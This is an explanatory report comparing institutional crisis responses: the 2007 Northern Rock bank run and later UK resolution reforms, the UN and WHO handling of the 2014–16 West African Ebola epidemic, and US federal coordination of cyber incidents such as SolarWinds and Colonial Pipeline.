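Lending between banks and the market for mortgage securities froze on Thursday 9 August 2007. Within a week, everyone with the power to act knew that Northern Rock was in trouble, four weeks before the run. The FSA contacted the firms it thought most at risk on Friday. On Monday 13 August Northern Rock told the FSA that it would face serious trouble if the freeze continued. The deputies of the three authorities discussed the bank on Tuesday, when the Governor, Mervyn King, learned of the problem. The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, heard on Wednesday. On Thursday Northern Rock's chairman, Matt Ridley, telephoned King, and they talked about a possible rescue loan.

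The authorities spent most of that time hoping that Northern Rock would be able to borrow in the markets again or that a bigger bank would buy it. The FSA encouraged and monitored the search for a buyer. Other banks wanted the Bank of England to lend more freely to the whole market, and the FSA passed on their request, though it later refused to say whether it had agreed with them. King turned the banks down, partly because of moral hazard, the danger that banks take bigger risks when they expect a rescue. The FSA chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote formally to Darling on 29 August. The three heads met on 3 September, 19 days after Darling first heard of the problem.

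One large high-street bank showed real interest in buying Northern Rock for two or three days, but it wanted to borrow as much as £30 billion for two years. The FSA was in touch with the bidder, but the Bank of England would have had to make the loan and the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, would have had to approve it. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, had taken no part in the talks and described the request as "one pretty vague telephone call" that had come through the FSA. He advised against the loan, Darling agreed, and the bidder never made a formal offer. A clearer request might not have helped, because King's lawyers had told him that a loan on commercial terms would count as state aid under European law.

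The search for a buyer ended on Monday 10 September. That day Sir John Gieve, a deputy governor of the Bank, first spoke to Applegarth about a rescue loan. Northern Rock had enough funding to last until 17 September, when it had planned to sell about £5 billion of mortgage securities that investors no longer wanted. The authorities agreed to its request to wait until the 17th to announce the loan, so that it could expand its website and prepare for worried customers.

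Rumours began on Thursday afternoon. At 4 pm the deputies brought the announcement forward to 7 am the next day, but the BBC reported the loan at 8.30 pm, before the authorities had finished negotiating its terms. Long queues formed on Friday. Northern Rock had only 72 branches, many with just a couple of counters, and a large withdrawal could take 15 minutes.

Savers had good reason to queue. The compensation scheme covered the first £2,000 of a deposit in full and 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £20,000 in the bank could lose £1,800 and wait months for the rest. King thought it rational to join the run once it had started. Savers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days, according to Bdaily.

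King thought only a government guarantee could stop the run, and only the Chancellor could give one. Gieve told Parliament that officials had realised beforehand that news of the loan might frighten savers, but Sants only vaguely remembered a working group mentioning a guarantee. King and Darling said they had not discussed one before Sunday 16 September. Darling decided that day to give the guarantee, but officials could not settle the terms before the markets opened the next morning. He announced it after 5 pm on Monday, about 92 hours after the BBC's report, and the run subsided.

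King defended the delay by saying it would have been irresponsible to announce a guarantee with the loan, because people would have asked why it was necessary. This is a reasonable argument against announcing the guarantee on Friday, but the authorities could still have drafted one and kept it ready.

### What the Treasury Committee found

The House of Commons Treasury Committee began an inquiry within days and published its Fifth Report, *The run on the Rock*, in January 2008. Geoffrey Wood advised the committee and then drew heavily on its evidence for his paper with Milne, so the two accounts are not independent. Both also rely on witnesses who were defending their own decisions.

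The committee put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors and their reckless reliance on the markets. It concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". It was not convinced that King should have worried so much about moral hazard in August, but it could not say whether more lending to the market would have saved the bank.

The committee noted that Darling accepted he had ultimately been in charge, but the three authorities did not seem to outsiders to have a clear leader. The committee found no sign of a strategy for talking to the public, and thought this had contributed to the run. It called the deputies' failure to plan for a guarantee "a serious error of judgement".

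The committee also criticised the authorities for not properly considering, before 2007, whether the Bank could lawfully lend in secret. They had to settle that question during the emergency. In 2009 the Public Accounts Committee returned to the 2004 exercise. Its chairman wanted the Treasury to act quickly on any weaknesses found in future exercises, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

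The Treasury Committee nevertheless advised against dismantling the three-party arrangement. It wanted one authority to have new powers over failing banks and to run a deposit protection fund that the banks would pay for. It said this authority should not be the FSA, because the system needed "creative tension", and proposed a new deputy governor at the Bank to head the work. The committee wanted clearer leadership, but it also wanted to separate supervising banks from dealing with their collapse. A supervisor may put off admitting that a bank is failing, since the failure reflects badly on its own work.

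### How much harm the split did

Even a single, well-led authority would have had few good options in September 2007. Ordinary insolvency law would have frozen Northern Rock's accounts and left savers waiting for their money. The Bank of England had bought a failing bank, Johnson Matthey Bankers, for £1 in 1984, but Northern Rock was a listed company, and its shareholders were entitled to time to consider a bid. King said he would have preferred to arrange a sale over a weekend, but this rule prevented it. Applegarth disagreed, and thought that announcing an offer from a well-known bank would have been enough to calm savers.

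In February 2008 Parliament gave the Treasury temporary powers over failing banks, which it used to nationalise Northern Rock. That September it used them again to transfer the savings accounts and branches of another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, to the Spanish bank Santander. In October the Bank of England lent to two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland. The loans reached £61.5 billion at their peak, and the Bank kept them secret for over a year.

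The same three authorities did much better this time, which Plenderleith attributes partly to their experience with Northern Rock. He also points out that secrecy was easier in 2008, when many banks were already borrowing from the Bank, and that officials still put parts of the operation together at the last minute. Even so, the improvement suggests that missing powers and lack of practice had done more damage than dividing responsibility among three authorities.

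The split in responsibility probably did the most harm in the final week. It muddled the possible buyer's request, and nobody made sure that a guarantee was ready or that the authorities gave the public one message. These failures made the run longer and more harmful. But Northern Rock ran out of funding because of its own business model, which its supervisor had failed to challenge in time.

### The repair

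The Banking Act 2009 made the emergency powers permanent and divided them between the Bank of England and the Treasury. The Bank could sell a failing bank to a private buyer or move its business to a temporary "bridge bank", and the Treasury could take it into public ownership. The FSA had already abolished the rule that made savers bear part of a loss, and it later raised the fully protected amount to £85,000.

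The government was slower to change who was in charge. It first proposed replacing the Standing Committee with a Council for Financial Stability. The Treasury Committee dismissed the plan as "largely cosmetic", according to MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*, and still couldn't tell who would have executive authority in a crisis. A new government then abolished the FSA through the Financial Services Act 2012. In April 2013, bank supervision returned to the Bank of England under a new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and a separate Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treat their customers.

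| Decision | In September 2007 | Since April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise a bank's financial health | FSA | PRA, within the Bank of England |
| Declare that a bank is failing and start resolution | No such power | PRA, then the Bank's resolution staff |
| Sell it or create a bridge bank | No such power | Bank of England, after consulting the Treasury |
| Nationalise it | No standing power | Treasury |
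| Authorise exceptional emergency loans | Chancellor | Chancellor, who can also order the Bank to lend |
| Commit public funds | Treasury | Treasury alone |

The Bank's resolution staff work separately from its supervisors, which preserves some of the tension that the Treasury Committee wanted. But the committee had imagined two institutions, and both groups are in the Bank under the same Governor. The supervisors also have to declare that a bank is failing before the resolution staff can use their powers, so the separation may not help much if the supervisors are reluctant to admit a failure.

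The 2012 Act requires the Bank to notify the Treasury as soon as it sees a material risk that a bank's problems will require public money. This rule is sensible, but late warning was not the problem in 2007, since Darling knew within a week. The more important change lets the Treasury act on the warning. ForexLive reported in January 2012 that the Bank had agreed to let the Treasury direct it in a crisis. Under the draft agreement, the Chancellor could make the Bank lend even to a bank it did not consider solvent.

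The reform also requires the Bank to get the Treasury's permission for any emergency loan outside its published schemes, because such loans can put public money at risk. At the peak of the secret lending in 2008, the Treasury had not promised to cover losses on £50.9 billion of the loans. The state owns the Bank, so taxpayers would probably have borne a large loss anyway.

Authorities can have clear rules for a crisis and still not practise using them. The BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* reported a Commons committee's later complaint that the authorities were holding too few crisis exercises. They have at least kept revising their agreement on who does what, most recently in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT publishes revised MoU on financial crisis management* (2025).

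### Silicon Valley Bank UK

The new system dealt with a sudden failure in March 2023. American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, on Friday 10 March. Customers quickly lost confidence in its British subsidiary, Silicon Valley Bank UK. That evening the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into a special insolvency procedure for banks, and that the firm performed no function critical to the financial system. Insolvency would have protected deposits up to £85,000, but many customers were start-ups that kept much more than that in their accounts and needed it to pay their staff.

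The plan changed over the weekend, as technology companies appealed to the government and the authorities looked for a buyer. By about 7 on Monday morning, roughly 60 hours after the American closure, the Bank of England had sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. Depositors kept all their money, about £6.7 billion, and could use their accounts as normal, but the owner lost its investment.

Each authority had a defined part in the decision. The PRA judged that the firm was failing, and the Bank chose the sale and carried it out after consulting the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Treasury changed the law so that HSBC could support its new subsidiary without breaking the rules that separate household banking from riskier business. Neither the government nor the deposit scheme had to pay for the rescue. But the government gave HSBC a valuable exemption, and HSBC later reported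 an accounting gain of about $1.5 billion on the purchase.

Five weeks had passed between Northern Rock's first warning and the guarantee, and its loan from the Bank of England eventually reached £27 billion. The comparison favours the reforms but falls well short of proving that they worked. Silicon Valley Bank UK was much smaller, its trouble began abroad, and HSBC could provide the cash it needed, whereas the only serious bidder for Northern Rock in 2007 had wanted £30 billion from the Bank of England. Silicon Valley Bank UK had also been a separate company only since August 2022. Before that it was a branch of the Californian bank, and a branch would have been harder to sell over a weekend.

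By 2023 Britain had both new powers and a new division of responsibility, so it is also impossible to say which reform mattered most. Bringing supervision and resolution into one institution removed a handover, which should improve the odds of success. But the authorities had already used resolution powers successfully in 2008 and 2009, before they abolished the FSA. They also could not count on finding another buyer like HSBC. In 2025 Parliament passed a law that lets the Bank of England use money raised from the banking industry to recapitalise a small failing bank, so that it can be sold or kept open even if no buyer will provide the capital.

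## The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016

Nobody has the final say in an international emergency the way the Chancellor did in the British bank crisis. When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, three governments, the World Health Organization (WHO) and dozens of aid agencies each had part of the job, and none of them could give orders to the rest. The Secretary-General of the United Nations, Ban Ki-moon, created a temporary response body alongside the WHO, which lasted a little over ten months and was something like the emergency bodies that some people now propose for AI.

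Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. The first known victim, a two-year-old boy in Guinea, died in December 2013, and the virus then spread for three months before anyone identified it. The epidemic had about 28,600 known cases and killed more than 11,300 people.

### Why the WHO was slow

The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alert, on 8 August 2014. By then about 1,600 people had caught Ebola. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts appointed by the WHO's Director-General at the request of its Executive Board, called the delay in declaring the emergency unjustifiable. Experienced WHO staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had sent warnings from the field. Either the staff's warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not see how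 serious they were.

The WHO had reasons to hesitate before declaring an emergency. Governments played down the outbreak because they feared for their economies, and their fear was justified, as more than 40 countries later imposed travel and trade restrictions that the WHO had not recommended. Critics had also attacked the organisation for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009. Hesitation was more likely still because the WHO could only declare a full emergency or none at all.

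The World Health Organization was also short of money and staff. Less than a quarter of its budget came from members' compulsory dues, which had lost a third of their purchasing power since 2000, and donors restricted most of the rest to purposes they chose. It had no core fund for emergencies. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, its regional office for Africa had fewer than ten people working on outbreaks and emergencies for the whole region.

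The WHO's constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority" for international health and lets it provide emergency aid when a government requests or accepts it. This gave the WHO a mandate to lead the Ebola response, but it had mostly set standards and given technical advice, and it lacked the means and habits to lead.

The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, where the heads of the main aid organisations meet during large humanitarian disasters, might have filled the gap. It divides the work into "clusters" such as health, food and water, each with a lead agency. The WHO did not brief the committee on Ebola until August. The committee's members then left the WHO in charge and never declared the highest level of humanitarian emergency. They were already dealing with four such emergencies, including Syria and South Sudan, and lacked expertise in epidemics. One agency's leader told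 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel that "to us the numbers were so small". The WHO and the committee's members could each reasonably wait for the other to act, and between mid-June and mid-September cases rose from 528 to 5,335.

### A new mission

On 29 August the presidents of the three countries asked the United Nations to coordinate international help. Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) on 17 September. Two days later, the UN General Assembly welcomed the plan in *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014) and called on all member states to support it.

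Ban set out the mission's design in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014). Its head would report directly to him, lead the operational response and give strategic direction to UN agencies and their partners in the region. The mission would also run a central system for buying and distributing supplies, organise training and collect data on the epidemic. It would have its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, and a crisis manager in each of the three countries. A special envoy, David Nabarro, would handle overall strategy and raise money.

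These powers were weaker than they look. The governments remained in charge of their own countries, and the WHO kept the lead on all health matters. The WHO answers to its member states through the World Health Assembly, not to the Secretary-General. The mission's authority depended largely on the consent of the heads of the UN agencies, who had agreed to work under its leadership.

Ban had promised that a senior WHO official would join the mission's leadership. At a planning conference in Accra in October, the agencies agreed instead on a WHO representative who would travel around the region. A United Nations (2016) report on the mission's lessons concluded that a resident WHO deputy would have helped the mission find epidemiologists sooner. In the meantime, Nabarro often had to supply the medical strategy himself.

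By the end of December the mission had 211 international staff in the region. The General Assembly had authorised about $50 million to fund the mission and Nabarro's office up to that point, while the UN estimated the cost of the whole international response at nearly $1 billion over six months. UNMEER therefore mostly coordinated the response and ran logistics, while other organisations did most of the treatment, burials and contact tracing.

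The first head of mission, Anthony Banbury, came from the UN department that supplies peacekeeping missions. *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017) describes how the mission used peacekeeping procedures to obtain large numbers of vehicles and other equipment, often from missions already operating elsewhere. Recruitment went much worse, because the UN's staff lists had no qualified epidemiologists and its rules did not allow the mission to hire them temporarily at short notice.

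### Seventy per cent in sixty days

The mission's best-known target was to have 70% of patients in isolation and 70% of the dead buried safely within 60 days of 1 October. Both figures were to reach 100% after 90 days.

Such a target could be enough to turn an epidemic around. For example, suppose each patient infects two others, at home or at the funeral, and isolation and safe burial together prevent all these infections. If responders reach 40% of patients, every 100 patients infect 120 more people and the epidemic keeps growing. If they reach 70%, every 100 patients infect only 60, and the epidemic shrinks with each round of infection.

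By 1 December responders were isolating more than 70% of patients in Guinea, Liberia and most of Sierra Leone, though not in four of Sierra Leone's western districts. They were burying about 95% of the dead safely in Liberia and Sierra Leone and 88% in Guinea. A month later there were enough burial teams for all the dead, but responders were still not isolating every patient, partly because the virus had moved into remote and border areas. These percentages covered only the patients and bodies that responders knew about, and the following summer people who were on no contact list were still falling ill.

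It is hard to say how much UNMEER contributed to this. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October, when the mission had barely opened. Local health workers and MSF had been there for months. The United States, Britain and Cuba sent large contingents, and the African Union deployed 720 volunteers from December. Some of that help also came late. The 11 treatment units that the American military built or supported in Liberia treated only 28 Ebola patients. *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016), the report of a UN High-level Panel that Ban appointed, gives much of the credit to communities. The panel repeatedly heard that progress began only when responders worked with traditional leaders and local groups instead of lecturing them.

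Lupel and Snyder accept that they cannot isolate the mission's effect. They point out that the worst case did not happen, but this is weak evidence of any one organisation's effect, because many things changed at once. American epidemiologists had warned that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by mid-January, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting.

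The target also did harm, because health workers concentrated on Ebola while other care collapsed. Liberia suspended routine measles vaccination, and one study estimated that 70,000 cases of malaria in Guinea went untreated in 2014. Ban's letter had listed "ensure essential services" among the mission's priorities, but it became clear at the Accra conference that UNMEER had neither the money nor the expertise to do so. That left the agencies and governments to protect ordinary health care while everyone was counting beds and burials, much as the multitask model would predict.

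### Handing back the outbreak

Ban had clearly promised to disband the mission, but his condition for doing so, that Ebola "no longer poses a grave threat" to the people of the affected countries, was vague. Nobody had written a transition plan at the start, and planning began only in February 2015. UNMEER closed its office in Mali in March, its office in Liberia in May, and those in Guinea and Sierra Leone on 31 July. The next day the WHO took over the UN's whole Ebola response.

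The epidemic was not over when the UN mission closed. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) complained in July that the region still had 20 to 25 new cases a week. The UN web page *UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER)* states that the mission closed after achieving its core objective of "scaling up the response on the ground". UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's original objective had been to work with others to stop the outbreak.

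Even so, the handover seems to have worked. The mission shrank over six months while the agencies expanded. The mission's crisis managers stayed on in Guinea and Sierra Leone under the WHO, which kept people who knew the operation in place, and Nabarro remained special envoy throughout. The WHO had also been gaining influence within the mission since the spring, as the work shifted from building treatment centres to tracing chains of infection. It declared the international emergency over in March 2016, and responders quickly contained the small flare-ups that followed. The WHO did better after taking over than it had as the first responder, though by then it had far fewer cases and much more help.

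### Paying for recovery

No single body took charge of recovery. Each government wrote its own plan, and the Mano River Union, a group of four West African states, provided the framework for a regional plan. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had worked on recovery during the emergency and had helped arrange payments for nearly 38,000 health workers. It could continue this work without waiting for UNMEER, the UN's emergency Ebola mission, to leave.

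Donors met in New York on 10 July 2015, three weeks before the mission closed. The three countries wanted $3.2 billion for their national plans over two years. The conference raised $3.4 billion in new pledges, which brought the total to about $5.2 billion by the UN's count.

It is much less clear how much of the money arrived. In January 2016 the charity Oxfam said that donors had yet to deliver $1.9 billion of the $5.8 billion it had counted in pledges, and that it had difficulty tracing the other $3.9 billion. The money went through many donors and programmes, and no institution had to account for all of it. Japan's Reconstruction Agency at least gave the public one office to question about the rebuilding.

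### Should the UN do it again?

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel strongly recommended against another UN mission for a health emergency. It accepted that by September 2014 somebody had to do something highly visible, and that Ban's personal leadership had brought in money and foreign troops. But it thought UNMEER had done less well in the affected countries because it bypassed the cluster system. People there told the panel that the mission was unwieldy and took two critical months to establish itself. In September cases had been doubling about every three weeks, which would multiply them sevenfold in two months.

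The UN also closed a regional coordination centre that 11 countries had asked for, to make way for UNMEER. The centre cost less than the mission because the organisations taking part lent it their own staff. The panel thought a stronger version of the centre, together with a special envoy to provide political weight, would be a better model. But the centre had existed for only about two months, which is a short trial, and the epidemic had grown rapidly during that time.

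The High-level Panel judged UNMEER more favourably, finding that it made "a valuable contribution" at the height of the crisis, especially by supporting logistics and moving equipment across borders. But some people fighting the epidemic told the panel that they had never had any contact with the mission. The panel's report, *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (United Nations, 2016), recommends using existing or pre-agreed arrangements in future, above all the cluster system. It also proposes that if an epidemic caused a wider humanitarian emergency, the Secretary-General would appoint the head of a new WHO emergency centre to coordinate all the agencies.

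The criticism that the clusters were bypassed is stronger for the spring of 2014 than for September. If the WHO had brought in the other agencies in April or May, they could have started work through a system they knew. By September the agencies' leaders had considered using the clusters and decided against it, partly because many of them wanted direct command and control, which the clusters do not provide. Lupel and Snyder defend the mission on the grounds that no existing body combined medical expertise, logistics and access to heads of government, and that several UN agencies said they found it easier to raise money once the mission existed.

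They also argue that UNMEER corrected some of its mistakes. At first it gave orders from Accra with little input from charities, women's groups or the affected communities. In January 2015 a new head of mission, Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed, gave the country offices more freedom. In February, after the worst of the epidemic had passed, he set up a board that included frontline organisations.

None of these reviewers was entirely independent. The WHO's Director-General appointed the first panel, and Ban appointed the second. Lupel and Snyder's institute had helped Ban's office with its own review of the mission. The second panel's advice against improvising another mission like UNMEER is more telling because Ban had created UNMEER.

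### An emergencies programme inside the WHO

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel also considered a permanent new agency. It estimated that the agency would take one to two years and at least $100 million to set up, and another $100 million a year to run, before it did any work in the field. The agency would still need the WHO's scientists, adding an extra handover. The panel preferred to repair the WHO by merging its separate outbreak and humanitarian teams into one centre with its own oversight board.

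In May 2016 the World Health Assembly approved the WHO Health Emergencies Programme, which follows this design fairly closely. It has one budget and one line of authority from headquarters through the regional offices, which previously had a great deal of independence. An Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee monitors the programme and reports to the Assembly. The committee can embarrass the WHO but cannot give it orders, and it has warned repeatedly that the programme's funding is too small and too uncertain.

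Two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo soon tested the new arrangement. The government and the WHO ended the first, in the west of the country, in under three months in 2018, with 54 cases. The second, in the conflict zone of North Kivu and Ituri, lasted almost two years and killed nearly 2,300 people. The WHO sent staff quickly and had an effective vaccine, which it had lacked in 2014, but many residents distrusted health workers and armed groups attacked them. In May 2019 the UN appointed a coordinator to work alongside the WHO on security, politics and humanitarian aid, rather than creating another mission like UNMEER. This was close to what the 2015 panel had recommended.

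The WHO was again slow to declare an international emergency. Its emergency committee met four times before the Director-General did so in July 2019, nearly a year after the outbreak began. An independent commission later found that people working on the response, including WHO employees, had sexually abused local women. A single chain of command had helped the WHO send people faster, but had not ensured that it supervised them properly.

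COVID-19 led to another round of reviews. The Independent Panel's *The World Health Organization* (2021), a background paper for the main international inquiry, described the WHO's work as on a "substantively different scale" from its early response to Ebola, though with room for improvement. The inquiry thought that the WHO could have declared an emergency at least a week earlier than it did. The Independent Panel's *A road map for a world protected from pandemic threats* (2023) counted 16 reviews between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, and governments had carried out only some of their recommendations.

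The 2015 panel wanted an intermediate alert so that the WHO could summon help before a full emergency. Governments have since amended the international health rules, but they added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", rather than an intermediate one. It took effect in September 2025. The WHO's funding has not become more secure either. It cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after the United States, its largest government donor, announced that it would leave.

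Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who was president of Liberia during the epidemic, led the COVID-19 inquiry. Health Policy Watch's *World is not ready for the next pandemic* reported their suggestion that governments should perhaps split the WHO in two, with one part dealing only with emergencies. This would protect emergency work from the WHO's many other priorities. But the emergency body would still depend on the other half for scientific advice and for its relationships with health ministries between outbreaks. The 2015 panel rejected a separate agency because of this same dependence.

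## Cyber incidents in the United States

The UN's Ebola mission and the WHO led the response one after the other. In the United States, several agencies deal with a serious computer intrusion at the same time, each working on a different part of it. Their division of labour comes from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which officials usually call PPD-41 or Directive 41. President Barack Obama's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, hoped it would answer a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* reported her speech.)

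The directive creates three lines of work, each with a lead agency:

- Threat response deals with the attacker. The FBI collects evidence, works out who was responsible, looks for other victims and tries to disrupt the attack.
- Asset response helps the victim protect its systems, limit the damage and recover. This is the job of the Department of Homeland Security, since 2018 through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
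- Intelligence support informs the other two. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

The victim handles a fourth line of effort itself, which includes keeping its business running, notifying customers and meeting its legal duties. If the victim is a private company, the government typically takes no part in this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) says that, for the victim, these activities "may well be the most important".

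Nobody leads all the lines. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment, and disputes go to the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials chaired from the White House. The group can refer disputes it cannot settle to the president's national security committees.

### When the special arrangements begin

The lead agencies take on these roles in a "significant" incident, one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public safety or similar interests. Officials rate incidents from 0 to 5, and those rated 3 or above are significant.

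| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one of these, or on public confidence |
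| 2 | Medium | May have such an impact |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have such an impact |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

The scale is less precise than it looks. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, points out that the directive has no standard method for ranking incidents. Officials have to improvise each ranking, often before they know who the attacker is.

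An incident at a federal agency also counts as significant automatically if it is a "major incident" under the law on federal information security. But the agency that suffered the breach decides whether it was major, and may be embarrassed to call it that. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, CISA can only suggest the "major" label.

In a significant incident, the agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House committees can order one, and any two agencies that regularly take part in the Cyber Response Group can request one. The government must form one if the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The usual members are the three lead agencies, and the group can add others, including private companies.

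The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) also requires the group to dissolve once one agency can manage what remains of the response, which is a clearer ending than UNMEER had. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, due within 30 days, so the committee that oversees the response also commissions the review of it.

### Preserving evidence or restoring systems

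Investigators often want an infected computer left running, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may hold the best evidence, and alerts the intruder. Investigators may also want to watch the intruder to find other victims. The people responsible for restoring service want to wipe the machine and reinstall its software. The two groups' aims partly overlap, because a company that wipes one machine before investigators have found the intruder's other ways in may have to start again.

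Under Obama's directive, agencies must balance investigation against a quick return to normal, but neither has priority. For federal systems, the annex lets the agency that owns a system decide when to restart it. If the incident affects several agencies or services to the public, the lead agencies for threat and asset response and the White House budget office must first give the owner a joint written recommendation. The owner can ignore the recommendation, but the investigators and restorers have to agree on what to recommend.

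The conflict became public after July 2021, when a criminal gang called REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and encrypted the files of up to 1,500 businesses. The FBI obtained a key that could unlock the files. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI kept the key for almost three weeks because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the gang. REvil's servers went offline before the FBI could act. Meanwhile, some victims had rebuilt their systems from scratch.

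Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that the agencies had decided together to delay releasing the key. If so, the procedure worked, and the officials responsible for helping victims had a say in the decision, though the businesses harmed by the delay did not. With hindsight, the FBI should have released the key sooner, but it could not have known that the gang would disappear.

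### SolarWinds

On 13 December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden a back door in Orion, a network management program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. FireEye had found it while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the infected updates, which SolarWinds had been sending out since March. The hackers exploited the back door against only some of them. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those victims, and attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

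That night, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, and told those with the necessary skills to copy the memory and disks of affected machines first. This was a sensible way to contain the breach while preserving evidence, but the least capable agencies were likely to lose the most evidence.

By 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had announced a coordination group, supported by the National Security Agency. They formed it in three days at most, after the hackers had gone unnoticed for about nine months.

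It was much less clear who was in charge. In February 2021, two months into the emergency, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the heads of the agencies handling the breach. They complained of a "disjointed and disorganized response" and asked the agencies to name a leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was already leading the response, which the senators had not known.

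The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the response in January 2022. The agencies told GAO that a central forum had improved coordination and that working with private companies had made the response more efficient. They also said that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult, and that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Because the agencies were assessing their own work, the problems they reported probably deserve more weight than the successes.

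Private companies did much of the decisive work. No federal agency had spotted the intrusion, and no general law required FireEye to report it. Microsoft took control of an internet address that the back door used to contact the hackers. With FireEye and the domain registrar GoDaddy, it turned the address into a switch that disabled many copies of the malware. The switch could not remove hackers who had already created other ways into a network. Agencies were still working to remove them when the coordination group stood down in April.

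### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. Shortly before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer from a criminal group called DarkSide. The hackers had encrypted business systems, and Colonial feared that they might also reach the pipeline's controls. Within about 75 minutes, it had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May, by which time panic buying had emptied thousands of petrol stations.

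Colonial called the FBI but not CISA. The FBI then told CISA, as the directive requires of whichever agency hears first. Four days after the attack, Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told a Senate committee that CISA was still waiting for the technical details it needed to warn other companies. He doubted that Colonial would have contacted CISA on its own. Colonial and the private investigators it had hired still held most of the information.

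The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response because fuel was the public's most urgent problem. Other departments relaxed rules on lorry drivers' hours and petrol blends. This work did not fit well into the directive's three lines, which concern the attacker and the victim's computers, although the annex provides for physical effects by letting a cyber group merge with the one managing a physical disaster. The Transportation Security Administration was responsible for pipeline security and had issued only voluntary guidelines.

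Colonial made the largest decisions itself. It chose to shut the pipeline, paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin (about $4.4 million) the next day although the FBI discourages such payments, and decided when to restart. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, which was a success for threat response but did not help the fuel supply. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging that Colonial's failure to plan properly for running the pipeline by hand had contributed to the shortages.

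The government responded by requiring companies to report cyber incidents. By the end of May 2021, pipeline operators had to report incidents to CISA, initially within 12 hours. In March 2022 Congress passed a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It will require companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

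Reporting to investors can also conflict with an investigation. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have generally had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Attorney General can delay disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. The Attorney General therefore decides whether an investigation takes priority over informing investors, whereas no rule assigned that kind of decision to anyone in the Kaseya case.

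### The Cyber Safety Review Board

On the day Colonial restarted its pipeline, President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create an investigation body for major cyber incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board opened in February 2022 with 15 members, some from federal agencies and others from companies such as Google. Its supporters compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which has full-time investigators for plane crashes and can compel witnesses to give evidence. The cyber board's members had other jobs, and it could not issue subpoenas. The Biden administration asked Congress to give it that power, but Congress did not.

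Biden's order had named SolarWinds as the Cyber Safety Review Board's first subject, but the Department of Homeland Security instead assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The board never investigated SolarWinds. Doing so would have required it to examine the performance of its own department, which includes CISA.

Despite these limits, the board's April 2024 report on Microsoft was highly critical. In 2023 Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that the company had left an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department had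 discovered the intrusion, partly because it paid extra for detailed activity records.

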